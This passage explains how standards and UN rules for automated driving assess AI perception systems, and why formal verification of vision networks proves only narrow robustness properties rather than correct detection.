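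ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to AI in road vehicles, covers the training data, the testing of the trained model and the argument that the model is safe enough. An engineer following it might ask whether the training images include enough pale lorries. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover but prescribes no particular technology or test score.

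A UN working group on AI in vehicles lists ISO 21448 (2022), ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) and UL 4600 among its references, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A manufacturer can use evidence about learned features in a safety case under any of these standards, but none of them requires anyone to identify what the network's units respond to.

The UN's new rules on automated driving come in two versions with much the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan, South Korea and EU members, which recognise each other's approvals, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides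 it can't adopt the template has to tell the UN forum why.

The forum approved the rules in June 2026, and UN News expected them to enter into force about a month later. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the binding version, which will probably be Regulation No 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The forum may adopt an official guide to interpreting the rules in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

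A manufacturer has to show that its system meets the human-driver standard by presenting a safety case, with results from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Inspectors also audit how the company manages safety and check whether its simulations are credible. After the cars go on sale, the company has to monitor them and report serious events.

None of these requirements is about what a unit in a network responds to. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected to many details of the January draft, including a demand to document the qualifications of individual simulation staff. Its objections to the technical requirements don't mention any duty to explain a network's features, though such a duty would have been a much greater burden. It also quotes the draft, which describes itself as "performance based and technology neutral".

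However, the draft rules contained a statement on the use of AI. In *ADS* (2025), two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, proposed clarifying that statement.

The Alliance also pointed out that the draft requires manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without saying how many are enough or how to decide what is foreseeable. It warned that this would "effectively create an infinite test space". As an industry group, the Alliance has an interest in lighter rules, but the difficulty is real. Anyone can foresee that a car will encounter a lorry under an overcast sky, but it may take knowledge of this particular network's features to foresee that the network will miss it.

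A requirement to explain features would be hard to enforce at present. The Alliance says that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft calls for. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, the proposal to set up the UN working group on AI similarly stated that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop such systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the group added "Convolutional Neural Network" to its list of defined terms only in May 2026. It also reports that the group hasn't finished its main reference document, and that the forum has extended the group's mandate by a year so that it can submit the document in June 2027.

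Earlier UN guidance on AI in vehicles, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that an update to an AI function should not significantly change what the authorities have certified unless they certify it again. Inspectors can't tell from the network's weights whether an update makes such a change. They have to compare how the old and new versions behave, so they can miss any change that their test scenes don't reveal.

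Existing law relies on similar evidence. The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles set criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance and has been in force since September 2024, has sections on validating a system and monitoring it in use. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's FSD Supervised under this regulation in April 2026 but sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, as Popa reported. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviewers examined anything inside the network.

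### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. Such a proof can cover all images of a certain kind, rather than the limited number covered by tests. MIRI's 2013 post lists flight control software, railway control systems and pacemakers among the uses of formal verification.

For a vision network, the usual specification is that small changes to a photograph don't change the answer. If x₀ is the original image and f the network, the statement to prove is

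f(x) = f(x₀) for every image x in which each pixel differs from x₀ by at most ε

A single unit shows how such a proof works. With the Sobel filter's weights, the unit's response at the lorry's rear edge is 40, and a bias of −20 brings its output to 20. The nine weights add up to 8 if their signs are ignored, so if no pixel changes by more than 2 brightness levels, the response changes by at most 8 × 2 = 16 and stays between 24 and 56. The output then stays between 4 and 36, so the unit still detects the edge. This calculation covers all of the almost 2 million ways to change nine pixels by up to 2 whole levels each.

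In a deep network, the software can carry such ranges forward from layer to layer, but they soon become too wide. Suppose two units always have the same response, somewhere between 3 and 5, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but software that keeps only the two ranges calculates a range of −2 to 2, because the ranges don't record that the two responses are equal. After many layers, the calculated range may include both "lorry" and "no lorry" even if the network's answer never changes.

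An exact proof has to cover both states of each ReLU, passing its input on or outputting zero, wherever the permitted changes to the image could produce either. If 100 ReLUs could be in either state, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Verification software can rule out many of these without checking each one, but large networks remain difficult to verify.

A successful proof also covers only a limited range of image changes. In the earlier example, the proof covered changes of up to 2 levels, but fog changed the lorry's pixels by about 8. Moving the image sideways by one pixel changes some pixels at the edge of a black tyre by 110 levels, although a person would hardly notice the shift. Researchers can write separate specifications for shifts, rotations or a simple formula for fog, but each one covers only the changes it describes.

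The proof also does not show that the answer is right. If the network misses the lorry in the original photograph, the proof guarantees that it will miss the lorry in all the similar ones too.

To prove that the network finds every pedestrian, engineers would have to define a pedestrian's outline in terms of pixels. Defining it as a shape with a head, two arms and two legs would leave out someone in a wheelchair, a person carrying a large box and a child half hidden by a parked car. A looser definition would include statues, posters and reflections in shop windows. People trained networks on examples because they couldn't write this definition. MIRI's post quotes the computer scientist John Fox as saying that formal methods in general are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate conditions and hazards.

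Knowing what the features are could let engineers write some narrower specifications. If they knew that one group of units detected wheels and another detected the strip of shadow, they could try to prove that the network still detects a lorry when the shadow units output zero. A proof would rule out one way of failing. Engineers would still have to show by testing that the wheel units respond to real wheels.

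The software that comes after perception is easier to verify. At the speed of the car in the Williston crash, stopping takes about 78 metres, plus the distance the car covers before the brakes act. Engineers can require the planning software to brake whenever the car's list of objects includes a stationary lorry in its path at that distance, and they may be able to prove that it always does, but the proof doesn't cover cases where perception fails to put the lorry on the list.
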